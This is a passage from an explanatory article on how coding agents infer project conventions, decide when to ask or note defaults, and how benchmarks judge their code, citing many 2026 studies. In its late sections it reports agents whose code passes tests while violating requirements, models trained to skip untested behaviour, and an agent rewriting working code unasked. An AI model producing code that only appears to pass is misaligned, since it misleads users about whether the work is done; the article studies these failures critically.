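How much weight to give the prior is a judgment. If the agent knows that the shop is in Australia, where half a cent is rounded up, it might give the prior the weight of 40 observations, 39 of them for half up. The same ten calls would then put the estimate for half to even at 10 ÷ 50, or 20%. All these percentages estimate how the project rounds, not how it should round.

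The calculation also counts the ten calls as ten separate decisions. If someone wrote one chart and pasted it eight times, nine of the calls reflect a single decision. The estimate becomes (1 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2), or 33%, and half up is again the better guess. RepoNorm makes a similar correction. Jinja's `min` and `max` filters share a helper function, so RepoNorm doesn't count their matching behaviour as two independent examples.

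Copies are a growing problem because agents produce them. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) reports that agents often ignore existing code and write the same logic again, and that reviewers tend not to object. If an agent wrote those nine calls last month, an agent that follows them today would be treating a guess as evidence of what the shop wants. A call that names the rounding mode is better evidence, because it shows that somebody chose the mode. A plain `round()` in Python rounds half to even whether or not the programmer thought about it.

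The purpose of the code can matter more than any count. Suppose the nine calls that round half to even all label charts, and the one that rounds half up calculates customers' bills. Nobody checks whether a chart label should be 2 or 3, but customers and accountants check bills, and the quote has to match the bill. The agent might therefore count each chart call as a tenth of an observation and the billing call as a whole one:

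> estimate for half to even = (1 + 0.9) ÷ (4 + 0.9 + 1) = 1.9 ÷ 5.9 ≈ 32%

An agent doesn't need an exact calculation to identify a convention, but it has to open the matching files and see what they are for. If it stops after a search that finds nine matches for one convention and one for another, it will choose the wrong rule.

### Conventions from outside the project

A framework is ready-made code for the common parts of an application, and it comes with its own conventions. Django, a framework for Python websites, relies heavily on them and finds many of a project's parts automatically. Flask, another Python framework, requires the programmer to specify more.

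Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), in *Constraint decay*, found that agents did worse in Django than in Flask, even though Django's conventions are public and much the same in every project. They had agents build the same web service in eight frameworks and ran the same tests on every version. Averaged over GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Qwen3-235B, each run in two agents, the programs passed 49.3% of the checks in Flask and 25.4% in Django.

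The gap depended heavily on the model. In the agent OpenHands, GPT-5-mini scored 72.6% with Flask and 66.5% with Django, while Qwen3-Coder-Next scored 68.9% and 17.4%. Implicit conventions also can't fully explain the scores, because Hono, a fairly minimal framework, had the lowest average at 18.5%. The paper appeared at a conference in October 2026, but the models it tested are well behind the current best.

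The researchers call a related problem "constraint decay". They first let agents choose the design, then prescribed the program's structure, its database and finally how it accesses the database. Among the eight combinations of agent and model that did reasonably well at first, the share of checks passed fell by an average of 30 percentage points. An agent can therefore identify a project's structure correctly and still write worse code when it tries to follow that structure.

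Some of these failures are easy to catch. By default, the framework Fastify rejects certain requests that have no content, which caused half of the 20 logic errors the team analysed for MiniMax-M2.5. An agent that sends such a request to its own program will see the error at once.

When neither the project nor its framework settles a convention, the agent can turn to the law and custom of the field, as with tax rounding. Habits learned in training come last because they reflect other people's projects. The agent still falls back on them wherever other evidence is missing, and it sometimes follows them when it shouldn't. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes models that wrote a page's styling directly into its elements although the prompt required a separate style file. In at least one task, the prompt also required everything in a single file, so the model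 could not have met both requirements.

### When the habit is a defect

Sometimes all the evidence points to a habit that is simply wrong. Suppose the shop's code calculates money in binary fractions throughout, and none of its buttons has a name that a screen reader can announce. The agent has three ways to write the calculator:

| Approach | Money in binary fractions | Unlabelled buttons |
| --- | --- | --- |
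| Match the habit | Quotes agree with bills, but the rounding errors spread | A blind employee can't use the calculator |
| Do better in new code only | Quotes and bills can differ by a cent | The calculator works and the other pages stay the same |
| Fix the whole project | The checkout or old records may break | Pages change that nobody asked about |

The agent should report the defect whichever of the three approaches it takes. Reporting it doesn't replace choosing an approach, because the agent still has to write the calculator.

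The agent should label the buttons it adds, even if the existing ones are unlabelled, since a labelled button works fine beside an unlabelled one. Money is harder to handle because the calculator and the checkout have to agree. On the sale of 24.85, the calculator could correctly show 27.34 while a checkout that uses binary fractions charges 27.33, so the customer would see two different prices.

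If the checkout already has a function that calculates tax, the calculator should call it instead of duplicating it. The quote will then match the bill, and a later fix to that function will correct both. The agent can still use exact decimals for any arithmetic the calculator does itself. But the agent shouldn't follow existing code for consistency when doing so would cause serious harm, as with the unsafe database commands.

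It is unclear how readily models pick up bad habits from code. *SoK* (2025), a review of security problems in AI coding tools, showed models either functions with known security flaws or repaired versions of the same functions. Models that saw the repaired versions did not reproduce fewer flaws than those that saw the flawed ones. But one short function probably influences a model less than a whole repository does. The sentence that Xu and Wu recommend could also lead an agent to copy bad habits, because it tells the agent to follow the code even where the instruction file forbids a bad practice.

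Code that looks wrong may also be deliberate. Tiktoken, a library that splits text into pieces for language models, repairs certain malformed characters and then tries again. The repair looks unnecessary, but a comment explains why it is there. When DeepSeek V4 Flash added a new way to split text, it left out the repair. All 18 tests passed, but the new code would have mishandled text containing those characters. Before calling something a defect, an agent should look for a comment, a test or an old commit that explains it.

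Repairing the whole project without asking is the riskiest approach. When Codex rewrote working code to match an outdated file, the tests usually failed because other code relied on the code it had replaced. Other code can also rely on a real defect. A developer who repairs the original defect may miss a duplicate that an agent added later, so the agent's report should list every place where it found the problem.

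The agent can also suggest a line for AGENTS.md, such as "New code uses exact decimals for money; the checkout code doesn't yet." Otherwise the next agent to work on the shop will find binary fractions everywhere and may reasonably conclude they are the convention.

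## When should it ask, and when should it choose and say so?

Searching the repository doesn't always show the agent which convention to follow. The shop's code may never have rounded a price before, or the site may have two checkouts that round differently. The agent can then apply a default silently, apply one and mention it in a note, or stop and ask. Each option takes some of the manager's time, whether to find and undo a hidden mistake, read a note, or answer a question.

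Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz described a way to compare such options in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His example was LookOut, a program that read a user's email and could open the calendar to arrange a meeting. It estimated how likely the user was to want this, then chose whichever of doing nothing, asking or acting had the highest expected value. A coding agent can treat a gap in a request in much the same way.

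### What each option costs

The expected costs are:

> silent default: (1 − p) × L
>
> default with a note: n + (1 − p) × M
>
> question: c

Here p is the chance that the default is right. L is the loss from discovering a wrong default late, and M is the loss from discovering it early through the note. Reading the note takes effort n, and answering the question takes effort c.

Suppose L is 60 minutes, M is 10, n is half a minute and c is 3. These numbers are invented, but they show how the best option changes with p:

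| Chance that the default is right | Silent default | Default with a note | Question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99.5% | 0.3 minutes | 0.55 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 90% | 6 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 60% | 24 minutes | 4.5 minutes | 3 minutes |

Saying nothing is the best option in the first row, which might describe putting multiplication before addition. Leaving a note is best in the second, which might describe copying a tax rule from the checkout. Asking is best in the third, where the agent might be guessing the shop's country from a request in English.

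Silence is better than a note when (1 − p) × (L − M) is less than n, which here means the chance of being wrong is below 0.5 ÷ 50, or 1%. A note is better than a question when (1 − p) × M is less than c − n, which means the chance of being wrong is below 2.5 ÷ 10, or 25%. The agent should therefore stay silent when its chance of being right is above 99%, ask when it is below 75%, and use a note in between. That middle range is wide, but people often overlook it and treat asking and guessing as the only options.

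L appears only in the formula for silence. If a mistake would do a lot of harm if discovered late, such as a year of quotes with the wrong tax, the agent has a strong reason to tell the manager what it chose, but not necessarily to ask. If L rises to 3,000 minutes, the agent needs to be more than 99.98% sure before it stays silent, but the boundary between a note and a question stays at 75%.

A high M favours asking. Some work, such as changing how the database stores every price, is hard to undo even if the manager objects on reading the note. If M is 50 minutes, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 95% sure. If the agent is about to email customers or delete records, finding a mistake early may be no better than finding it late.

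At the other extreme, the agent can move the total from below the input field to beside it in a minute, whenever the manager notices. With L and M both at one minute, saying nothing takes the least time on average, even if the agent has only an even chance of being right.

The formulas count the manager's time, but a wrong default can also cost customers money or shut out a blind employee. The agent should include those harms in L and M, even though the manager won't suffer them.

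### What late changes cost in practice

Few people can say how much time a late discovery wastes, but researchers have measured how much code agents rewrite. *The 2× Rework Tax* (2026), an article for users of Codex, summarises a September 2026 study by Jiang and colleagues. The team replayed the edits from 3,553 sessions in Baumann and colleagues' data to see what the agent had already written when the user raised a new requirement.

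Agents deleted or replaced an average of 57.5 lines of their own code in the five edits after a new requirement, compared with 29.4 lines after comparable edits in the same sessions that did not follow a new requirement. About three quarters of the lines lost to new requirements had survived at least three earlier edits, so most of them weren't just rough drafts.

The comparison doesn't show that late requirements caused the extra rework. Users may speak up when the code is already going wrong, and the agent might have rewritten much of it anyway. When the researchers matched the edits more strictly, the ratio fell from 1.96 to 1.66, and its margin of error barely included 1, which would mean no difference. The count of lost lines is also rough because it can include lines that the agent only moved or reformatted.

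Jiang and colleagues also tested two agents on 25 tasks, revealing a constraint either at the start or one round later. In the second round, agents changed 9.3 lines if they had just learned of the constraint and 0.1 if they had known all along. This effect of timing is small and unsurprising, since a new constraint usually requires some new code. One of the agents changed fewer lines in total when it learned of the constraint late. Final test correctness was 95.0% with early disclosure and 92.9% with late.

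An agent can replace 28 lines in seconds, but the manager still has to notice the problem, explain it, and check that the repair worked. The number of lines is therefore a poor measure of what the manager loses. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) suggests that the checking matters. Agents added newly requested behaviour correctly at the first attempt in 77.3% of cases. But when a stage of the work failed its checks and the agent received feedback, only 15.4% of those stages became fully correct within two revisions. Of the requirements that had already worked, 11.4% failed a later check. So even an early correction can break something else, and M should include that risk.

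Even if an agent asked every question at the start, some requirements would still change later. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites a study of 11,579 sessions in which developers rarely specified a task fully at first and refined it as they went. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026), 33 of 40 follow-up sessions substantially changed the requirements, and the changes more often added new behaviour than clarified existing behaviour.

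*The 2× Rework Tax* recommends a stricter rule, under which the agent can't edit any file until the user has specified the behaviour and the constraints. About 82% of the late requirements were preferences, and the article concludes that users could nearly always have stated them at the start. But some people only discover a preference along the way, like the physician in Ferrari and colleagues' interviews who changed the software's main aim halfway through. Jiang and colleagues also detected late requirements in only 18% to 22% of the sessions they could check from the beginning, so a compulsory questionnaire would interrupt everyone to prevent a problem that appeared in a minority of sessions.

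### Twenty gaps at once

A quote calculator can easily have twenty gaps. If each default has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all twenty are right is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, and on average two will be wrong. Using the times above, twenty silent defaults take an expected 120 minutes, twenty notes take 30, and twenty separate questions take 60.

Asking all the questions in one message saves time, because much of the time a question takes is the interruption. Suppose the manager needs two minutes to switch from other work and one minute to answer each question. Twenty questions in one message then take 22 minutes, which is less than the notes take. Once the agent has to interrupt the manager anyway, each extra question takes only one more minute, so it is worth adding any question where the default has less than a 95% chance of being right.

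That assumes the manager answers the twentieth question as carefully as the first, which is unlikely. OpenAI warns in its guidance that people who get too many requests for approval stop reading them. The agent can shorten the list by first asking the question that fills the most gaps. The shop's country, for example, determines the tax rule, the usual currency, the decimal mark and the order of dates.

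*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) argues that one precise question is more useful than ten vague ones. It measures how many turns of conversation eleven agents needed to recover a missing requirement. GPT-5-Coder took 1.5 turns on average and Qwen2.5-Coder took 2.4. Both models are well behind the current best, but the gap shows that how much of the manager's time an agent takes depends partly on how well it asks.

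Whether to ask also depends on who is answering. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, had six models question simulated users about 341 software projects. The users' personalities were modelled on real sessions. Conversations with expert users were short and efficient, while those with vague users were longer and produced little. If two questions in a row get vague answers, the agent should probably build a simple version, list its defaults, and let the manager react.

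### When nobody is there to answer

A question takes three minutes if the manager is at the desk, but an agent that asks at six in the evening and waits for an answer loses the whole night. With M at 10 minutes, even a default that is certain to be wrong wastes only 10.5 minutes if the agent leaves a note, so the agent should choose a default, note it and carry on.

But M will rise above 10 minutes if the agent spends the night building on its guess. It can limit the increase by first doing the work that doesn't depend on the answer, and by keeping the guess in one clearly named setting. Its report should open with the unanswered question. The agent should not do anything overnight that the manager can't reverse, such as sending the quotes. If the missing information is private, like the shop's discount rule, the agent should leave the setting empty instead of inventing a value.

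Asking before the manager leaves is better still. *SWE-Clar* analyzes real conversations between clients and freelancers on Upwork. Of the requirements that clients left out of the original request but later revealed, an average of 69.2% came out in the first quarter of the conversation. The timestamps don't show when the freelancer started programming, but much of what clients add evidently comes out early.

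### Do agents ask the right questions?

Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, tested a way to make agents ask more sensibly. They removed details from the issues in SWE-bench Verified and used separate agents to decide whether something was missing and to write the code. In March 2026, the separate agents solved 69.4% of the tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. The separate agents asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones.

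Other tests are less encouraging. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes one to three details from each of 419 programming problems and lists the question that would recover each detail. One problem asks for "the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. The ten kinds of gap include units, output format and numerical precision, such as how many decimal places to print. Models that were good at writing code were not necessarily good at noticing gaps, and more reasoning barely helped.

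The same group then compared four ways of deciding when to ask, in Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*. The first leaves the decision to the model. The second is Edwards and Schuster's approach. The third, ClarifyGPT, dates from 2024 and generates several programs, runs them, and asks a question if they behave differently. The fourth is the group's own method, CONTRA. These are averages for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro:

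| Method | Share of the listed questions that the agent asked | Share of the agent's questions that were on the list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model decides | 19% | 42% |
| Ask or Assume | 24% | 33% |
| ClarifyGPT | 28% | 17% |
| CONTRA | 38% | 45% |

By this measure, more than half of the questions were therefore needless, whichever method the agent used. Agents also missed most of the important questions. With every method except ClarifyGPT, the share of important questions they missed was larger than the share of their own questions that were needless. When GPT-5.5 decided for itself, 59% of its questions were on the list, but it asked only 15% of the questions it should have asked.

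These figures probably make agents look worse than they would in a real project. The models ran with little reasoning, and the problems came without a repository where an agent could look for answers. A sensible question also counted as needless if the annotators hadn't thought of it. The annotators deliberately deleted details that nobody could reliably infer, so not asking was nearly always a mistake, which wouldn't be true of conventions.

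Models seem to have more trouble choosing which questions to ask than thinking of them. When CONTRA asked models to keep listing possible questions, they produced most of the questions on the paper's list in about four rounds, along with many that weren't on it.

CONTRA then filters the questions by checking whether the answer would change the program's output. For each question, it generates two plausible answers and writes three programs for each. It runs all six on the same inputs and keeps the question only if the two groups give different results. For example, it keeps a question about how to round half a cent, because the two groups will compute different tax on 24.85. It drops a question about whether the parser should use a loop, because the totals will be the same either way.

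This filter tests whether the answer to a question matters, but not whether the agent could have guessed it. "Should multiplication come before addition?" would also pass, because the two answers give different totals for 12.40 + 3 × 4.15. CONTRA has an earlier check that removes questions the request already answers, but the check has to cite the words that answer them, and nobody wrote the convention down. A later step that picks which questions to ask might still drop this one, but an agent using the method should also check whether a convention already answers it.

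### What questions add to the finished code

Asking questions makes a large difference when the missing information is private. *SWE-Clar* has 100 tasks based on real Upwork jobs that each paid at least $4,000 in total. An agent starts from an incomplete request, can ask a simulated client unlimited questions, and then has to build the software without further help. In a separate run, it answers some of the 512 questions that test whether it understood what the client wanted.

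GPT-5.6 Luna delivered working software in 6% of the tasks when it asked nothing, 49% when it questioned the client, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start. The smaller model GLM-5.3 Flash succeeded in 5%, 39% and 71% under the same conditions. Asking questions therefore closed about half to two thirds of the gap caused by missing information, but at least a quarter of the tasks failed even with complete requirements.

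All nine models in the study could question the client. GPT-6 Astra did best, at 67%, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 at 60%, though the margins of error overlap. Models that understood the requirements better also tended to deliver more working software. But even after the client had fully disclosed requirements that were missing at first, the models later described 3% to 6% of them incorrectly. The cost formula therefore slightly overstates the benefit of asking, because it assumes that a question always settles the matter.

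The benchmark also keeps c low. The simulated client never tires of answering, and extra questions don't lower the score, so an agent has no reason to limit them. The jump from 6% to 49% shows how much a freelancer needs to learn from a client, but not how often an agent should interrupt someone who asked for a small calculator.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, did count the questions. They removed information from reports of software bugs, had one model ask questions before another wrote the repair, and trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask better ones. These are the results for 250 bug reports:

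| Who asked the questions | Average number of questions | Bugs fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, with the complete report | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI led GPT-5 by only three bugs, so the two were about equally useful, but CLARITI needed about two fewer questions. Its training rewarded questions that the user could answer and questions about details that make a bug easier to fix, above all the exact error.

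Many of the questions failed the second test. Only 37% of GPT-5's questions were about information that was in the complete report but missing from the shortened one. Answerable questions tend to be about things the user can see or do. A user can paste an error message but probably doesn't know the order in which the program's internal parts run. For the shop, "Can you send me a recent receipt?" is better than "Which rounding mode do you use?", and a receipt would also show the currency and date format.

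Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions actively harm the result, but the evidence for harm is weaker than it looks. When they trained a version of CLARITI without the reward for answerable questions, it fixed only 24.4% of the bugs, hardly more than with no questions. However, that version's questions were about as answerable as GPT-5 nano's, which helped to fix 29.6%, so something else about the questions must have mattered too.

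### Why agents misjudge their chances

To use the cost formulas, an agent needs an estimate of p, and the obvious approach is to have the model state how sure it is. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026), models gave one number at each step for their confidence in the next action and another for how incomplete the request was. If a user asks for "a shirt", an agent may be unsure because the shop sells hundreds of similar shirts or because the user didn't give a size, and only the missing size is a reason to ask.

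The agent asked for clarification when the second number passed a threshold. In June 2026, this helped GPT-5.1 and four other models, on average, make better choices about when to ask in simulated shopping and household tasks. It hasn't been tested on code.

Matsnev notes that agents tend to be overconfident, and even slight overconfidence can waste a lot of time. Suppose an agent believes its default is 99.5% likely to be right when the true figure is 90%. It will stay silent and lose 6 minutes on average, compared with 1.5 if it had left a note. A fixed threshold also doesn't account for the consequences of a mistake, though an agent should need to be surer about the tax than about the position of the total.

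Another common approach is to have the agent generate several solutions and run them, rather than ask the model how sure it is. If the solutions all behave the same way, the agent treats the request as clear. But Richter and Papadakis found in July 2026 that models often settle on one wrong reading. On their beginner-level tasks, vaguer descriptions raised the share of such cases from about 10% to between 23% and 55%.

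The effect was smaller elsewhere. On the HumanEval exercises, the rate started at about 3% and rose by a factor of 1.07 to 3.67. On a set of competition problems, it was already 18% to 32% and didn't rise. The vaguer versions of both sets still contained examples of inputs and correct outputs, which made up for some of the missing information. So a manager may prevent more mistakes by adding one worked quote to the request than by adding another paragraph of description.

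Agreement is not a reliable test of whether to ask, because it shows how consistently a model makes a choice, not how likely the user is to want it. If an agent writes the quote calculator ten times and uses Python's `round()` on exact decimals each time, all ten versions will charge 2.48 in tax on 24.85. The agent won't ask because the versions agree, but an Australian shop needs 2.49. Comparing models from different companies is of limited help, since they often make the same wrong choice.

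Richter and Papadakis also simulated the conversations that follow. GPT-4.1-mini asked a question whenever its solutions to an ambiguous task disagreed, and another model answered as the user. The share of correct solutions rose from 36.4% to 46.8% after one question and to 51.3% after about four, still below the 76% or so reached with the original descriptions. In 23% of the tasks, the initial solutions all agreed on a wrong answer, so the model never asked.

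Some questions also missed the error. If two wrong programs differ only in how they treat an empty list, the question will be about empty lists, not the mistake both make. After the first question, the share of tasks where all the solutions agreed on a wrong answer rose from 23% to 37%, because the replies removed the disagreement without correcting the error.

Generating more solutions helps only a little. To have a 95% chance of seeing a reading that the model produces 1% of the time, an agent would need about 300 solutions, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. Richter and Papadakis estimate that generating that many for each of their 378 short tasks would cost over $391 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with about $13 for ten each. If the model never produces the manager's reading, no number of solutions will reveal it.

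The agent can better estimate how likely its default is to be right by checking what the default is based on. The function that rounds the checkout's tax gives it good reason to be confident. It should be less sure if it is relying only on what programs usually do, even if it would make the same choice every time. If the answer is a private fact, such as the discount rule, an invented value has almost no chance of being right.

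### What belongs in the note

An agent can't mention every choice it makes. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) found an average of 3.8 assumptions in each of 180 pieces of generated code, which averaged just under 11 lines. Wu counts something as an assumption if the request doesn't state it, the code behaves as if it were true, and another choice would also have satisfied the request but made a meaningful difference.

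One request was to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. The seven-line answer involved four choices that the request didn't mention: returning the positions of the numbers instead of the numbers themselves, stopping at the first matching pair, returning an empty list if there was no match, and using extra memory to run faster.

At the same rate, a 300-line quote calculator would contain about a hundred assumptions. The manager would need almost an hour to read them at half a minute each. The rate may not hold for longer programs, where one decision can shape many lines, but a complete list would still be too long.

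The formulas give a test for which assumptions to include. A line in the note is worth its reading time if the chance of being wrong, multiplied by the time that an early discovery would save, is greater than n. With invented but plausible numbers for the calculator:

| Default | Chance that it is wrong | Minutes saved by early discovery | Expected saving in minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiplication comes before addition | 0.1% | 50 | 0.05 |
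| The total appears below the input field | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| An empty field produces a message | 5% | 2 | 0.1 |
| Half a cent of tax rounds up, once per quote | 10% | 50 | 5 |
| Staff type prices without tax | 20% | 300 | 60 |

If n is half a minute, only the last two are worth a line. The position of the total is most likely to be wrong, but it doesn't need a note because the manager will see it on opening the page.

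Models can find many of these assumptions in finished code, but they don't always identify them exactly. Wu's best combination of open models scored 0.82 out of 1 for finding the right kinds of assumption, such as how the code handles errors, and 0.66 when it also had to describe the same decision as the reference list. The models were old, and GPT-4o wrote the reference lists, most of which nobody checked by hand. Two developers checked 111 of GPT-4o's assumptions and agreed that 110 were valid.

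How often an assumption appears is a poor guide to whether it belongs in the note. Assumptions about valid input appeared in 86% of the pieces and assumptions about security in only 3%. But one of the security cases was a login system that stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break easily. The system would pass a test of whether people can log in, and few managers would know to ask how it stores passwords. The agent should use a safe method from the start, since mentioning MD5 in the note would not make it acceptable.

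Wu's tool also links each assumption to the lines it affects, so a developer can change the assumption and have the model rewrite only those lines. On the examples that people had checked, the best version found roughly the right lines for 64% of the assumptions, which is lower than one might expect for such short programs. If an agent keeps its rounding rule in one named place when it writes the code, this search is unnecessary, which lowers both L and M.

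Wu's experiments measure how well models find and revise assumptions, but not whether developers read them. The expected time a note takes depends heavily on whether it is read. Suppose the manager reads only half of the notes, and the wrong defaults in the others are discovered late. For a default with a 90% chance of being right, the expected time then rises from 1.5 minutes to 3.75, which is longer than asking takes. If the notes are short enough for the manager to read nine out of ten, the expected time is 1.95 minutes.

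The note should therefore put the most important default first, show its effect with a number the manager can check, and explain how to change it. For the quote calculator, the whole note could be:

> The calculator adds 10% to the price staff type, on the assumption that the price doesn't include tax. It rounds the tax once per quote, with half a cent going up, as your checkout does, so 24.85 becomes 27.34. You can change the rounding at the top of the calculator's settings file.

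If the shop's product pages already show prices with tax included, the first assumption is probably wrong. Before anyone uses the calculator for a customer, the agent should ask whether staff will type prices with or without tax.

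## How can we tell whether a chosen default was right?

If the manager reads the note, says nothing and starts using the quote calculator, the defaults may all be right, or the manager may have skipped the line about rounding. A default can also work for the manager but not for a customer. Anyone scoring an agent's defaults first has to decide whose view counts, and then find out what that view is.

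### Four meanings of "right"

A default can be right in the sense that:

- this user would have chosen it if the agent had asked
- most users who make the same request would choose it
- it meets whatever a standard or law requires
- it leaves other people unharmed

For most typed sums, multiplying before adding is right in all four senses. These defaults are right in some and wrong in others:

| Default | This user | Most such users | Standard or law | Other people |
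| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiplying first, for a manager who wanted a copy of the old machine on the counter | Wrong | Right | No rule | Unharmed |
| Copying the site's pale grey small text, which the manager likes | Right | Probably right | Fails WCAG | Some staff can't read it |
| Compulsory boxes for a first and a last name | Right | Right | Usually no rule | Customers with one name can't order |
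| Rounding tax up to the next yen, in a Japanese shop whose checkout rounds down | Wrong | Unclear | Allowed | The bill can be a yen lower than the quote |

Each meaning of "right" calls for different evidence. Only the user can say what they would have wanted, and even they may have had no view until they saw the result. A survey can show what most users would say. Checking whether a default follows a law or standard requires looking up the law or standard, and checking whether it works for the people it affects requires trying the software with them.

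A sensible default can also turn out to be wrong. If nine out of ten managers want quotes to match the checkout, matching them is a reasonable default, but it will be wrong for the tenth manager. One complaint is therefore weak evidence about how well an agent chooses defaults, and an evaluation needs to cover many requests.

Coding benchmarks rarely measure any of the four directly. They usually run hidden tests written around one reference solution, so they compare the agent's code with one developer's choices, and only on the behavior the tests cover. As a result, some programs pass even though they break a requirement, and some fail even though they do everything the user wanted.

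### Checking code that has already passed

The October 2026 audit by Yao and colleagues looked for programs that pass but shouldn't. Their method, TESTJACK, works through each passing run as follows:

1. An auditing agent sets up three copies of the project, one with the tested agent's change, one with the reference solution and one with neither. If a benchmark test passes on the unchanged copy, it provides no evidence that the change works.
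2. The auditor splits the request into separate requirements and notes which of them the benchmark's tests check.
3. It searches the tested code for likely faults, such as branches that no test runs or answers that someone typed in to satisfy a test.
4. For each suspected fault, it writes a new test of what the request requires. The test counts only if the reference solution passes it and the tested code fails it.
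5. A second agent judges each new test again with the request as its only authority, and discards tests of behaviour that the request doesn't call for.

Yao and colleagues call a run refuted if the tested code fails any test that remains after these checks. Suppose a benchmark checks the quote calculator only with 20 + 30. The auditor might add a test that enters 12.40 + 3 × 4.15 and expects 27.34 with tax. Even if the reference gives 27.34 and the tested code gives 70.30, the second agent still has to decide whether the request required multiplying first, since the manager never mentioned it.

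That last step matters because agents often write tests that are too strict. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), four coding agents, including Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, could see a correct implementation while they wrote checks for 291 tasks. None produced a faithful set of checks for more than 63% of the tasks, and the false alarms came from checks that asserted more than the specification required. Comparing code only with the reference solution would be worse still. Yao and colleagues cite an earlier method that did this, and reviewers could confirm as wrong only 28.6% of the solutions that differed from the reference.

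TESTJACK refuted 1,545 of 4,487 passing runs (34.4%) across five benchmarks and six models (Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). Counting the refuted runs as failures lowers the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. TESTJACK refuted 7.6% of passing runs on SWE-bench Verified and 43.5% on DeepSWE, although DeepSWE's makers wrote their tests by hand to avoid this weakness.

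TESTJACK's total of 1,545 includes requirements that the request stated in plain words, while the intent violation rate counts only rules that the request left out. In one task, the music server Navidrome needed a new database column for the locations of album pictures. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that used the column but never created it. The run passed because the benchmark's only graded test checked whether the program could find the picture files. The total isn't split into stated and implied requirements, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate for conventions.

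The method also can't detect a fault that the reference solution shares. If the reference calculator has pale grey text too, a test for readable text fails on the reference, so the auditor has to throw the test away.

Yao and colleagues also tried auditing only a few runs of each task and reusing the resulting tests on the rest. On three of the benchmarks, this partial audit refuted 1,863 runs, while the full audit had refuted 1,265. Only 49.2% of the partial audit's refutations matched the full audit. The researchers attributed this mainly to requests that left something unspecified, not to faulty tests. If so, two versions of the same method disagree widely when requirements are implied.

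### Letting the models vote

Yao and colleagues use the tested models to decide whether a reader could have inferred an implied requirement. A model "skips" a requirement if most of its passing runs on the task fail the new test for it. If at most half of the models skip the requirement, the researchers treat it as inferable and count the failures against the agents. If more than half skip it, they blame the request and don't refute any run for failing it. Failures on stated requirements always count, however many models skip them.

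Suppose six models each build the quote calculator, and a test checks for a clear message on division by zero. If two of the six skip the message, the share is 2 ÷ 6, or 33%, so the requirement counts as inferable and the runs that skipped it no longer pass. If five skip it, the share is 83%, so the request counts as ambiguous and every run still passes. The manager's request and the crashing program are the same in both cases, so the result changes only because the other models behaved differently.

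The rule gives a sensible answer in some cases. One DeepSWE task asked for a log window with a marker showing whether it is following the newest entry, but didn't define the marker for when automatic scrolling is off. With scrolling off and the window empty, the reference solution reports "no", while all 30 audited runs reported "yes". Both are fair readings, so it would be silly to fail the runs over this difference. The rule is also easy to apply, and when it wrongly excuses agents, it makes the audit's main finding more cautious.

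Judging a default by what most models do works badly for published standards. Huq and colleagues found text with too little contrast on all 90 of their generated websites. By that rule, every model would count as skipping the contrast requirement, so we would blame the request, even though WCAG gives the exact ratio. What most models do is some evidence of what most users would say, but it can't show what a standard requires or who gets hurt.

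Models also share misreadings, as Richter and Papadakis found on much simpler tasks. The six models in the audit come from only three companies, and three of the six are versions of Claude Opus. If those three share a habit, only one more model has to share it to make a majority. GPT-5.6 Sol produced all the audited runs on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, so on those benchmarks the rule would excuse any implied requirement that this model consistently skipped.

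Yao and colleagues give two reasons why an agent might recognise a requirement and still skip it: training that rewards passing tests gives no credit for untested behaviour, and the software around the model often includes instructions to make minimal changes. This could become circular, because if developers train models on tests that leave out error messages, the models will learn to skip them, and error messages will then count, under the rule, as something nobody could infer.

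The verdict also changes as models improve. If four of six models skip a requirement in June, the omission counts as a flaw in the request, but if only three of their successors skip it in December, it counts as the agents' mistake.

Another benchmark, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), checks requests for missing requirements instead of treating failure by every model as proof of a bad request. When two models had both failed a task, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol looked for behaviour that the hidden tests required but the specification omitted. The researchers kept 575 specifications as "hard but fair" because the search found no gap and the reference solution passed. This is better than counting failures, but the models that search for gaps may miss the same things as the models that failed. A later review led to rewrites of 22.7% of the specifications.

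We learn more by asking where the missing information was than by taking a vote among models. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026) did this for 200 inadequate agent-written tests. In 120 cases, the information was in files the agent could have opened. Most of the other 80 depended on a project convention that appeared only in the developers' own tests, which the benchmark had removed. The agents deserve the blame for the first group but not for most of the second, and a vote would not separate the two.

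### Six agents and one vague contract

A classroom exercise from the University of Texas shows that agreement among agents can be weak evidence that a default is right. The slides, *Use agents to expose interface ambiguity*, describe a short specification for a rate limiter, which stops a client from using a service too often. Each client has a balance of tokens that refills over time up to a maximum, and every request spends some. Six agents (two on Claude Haiku, two on Sonnet, one on Opus and one on GPT-5.5) each built the limiter, and the instructors fed each program the same 22 events.

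| Case the specification left open | What the agents' programs did | What the instructors wanted |
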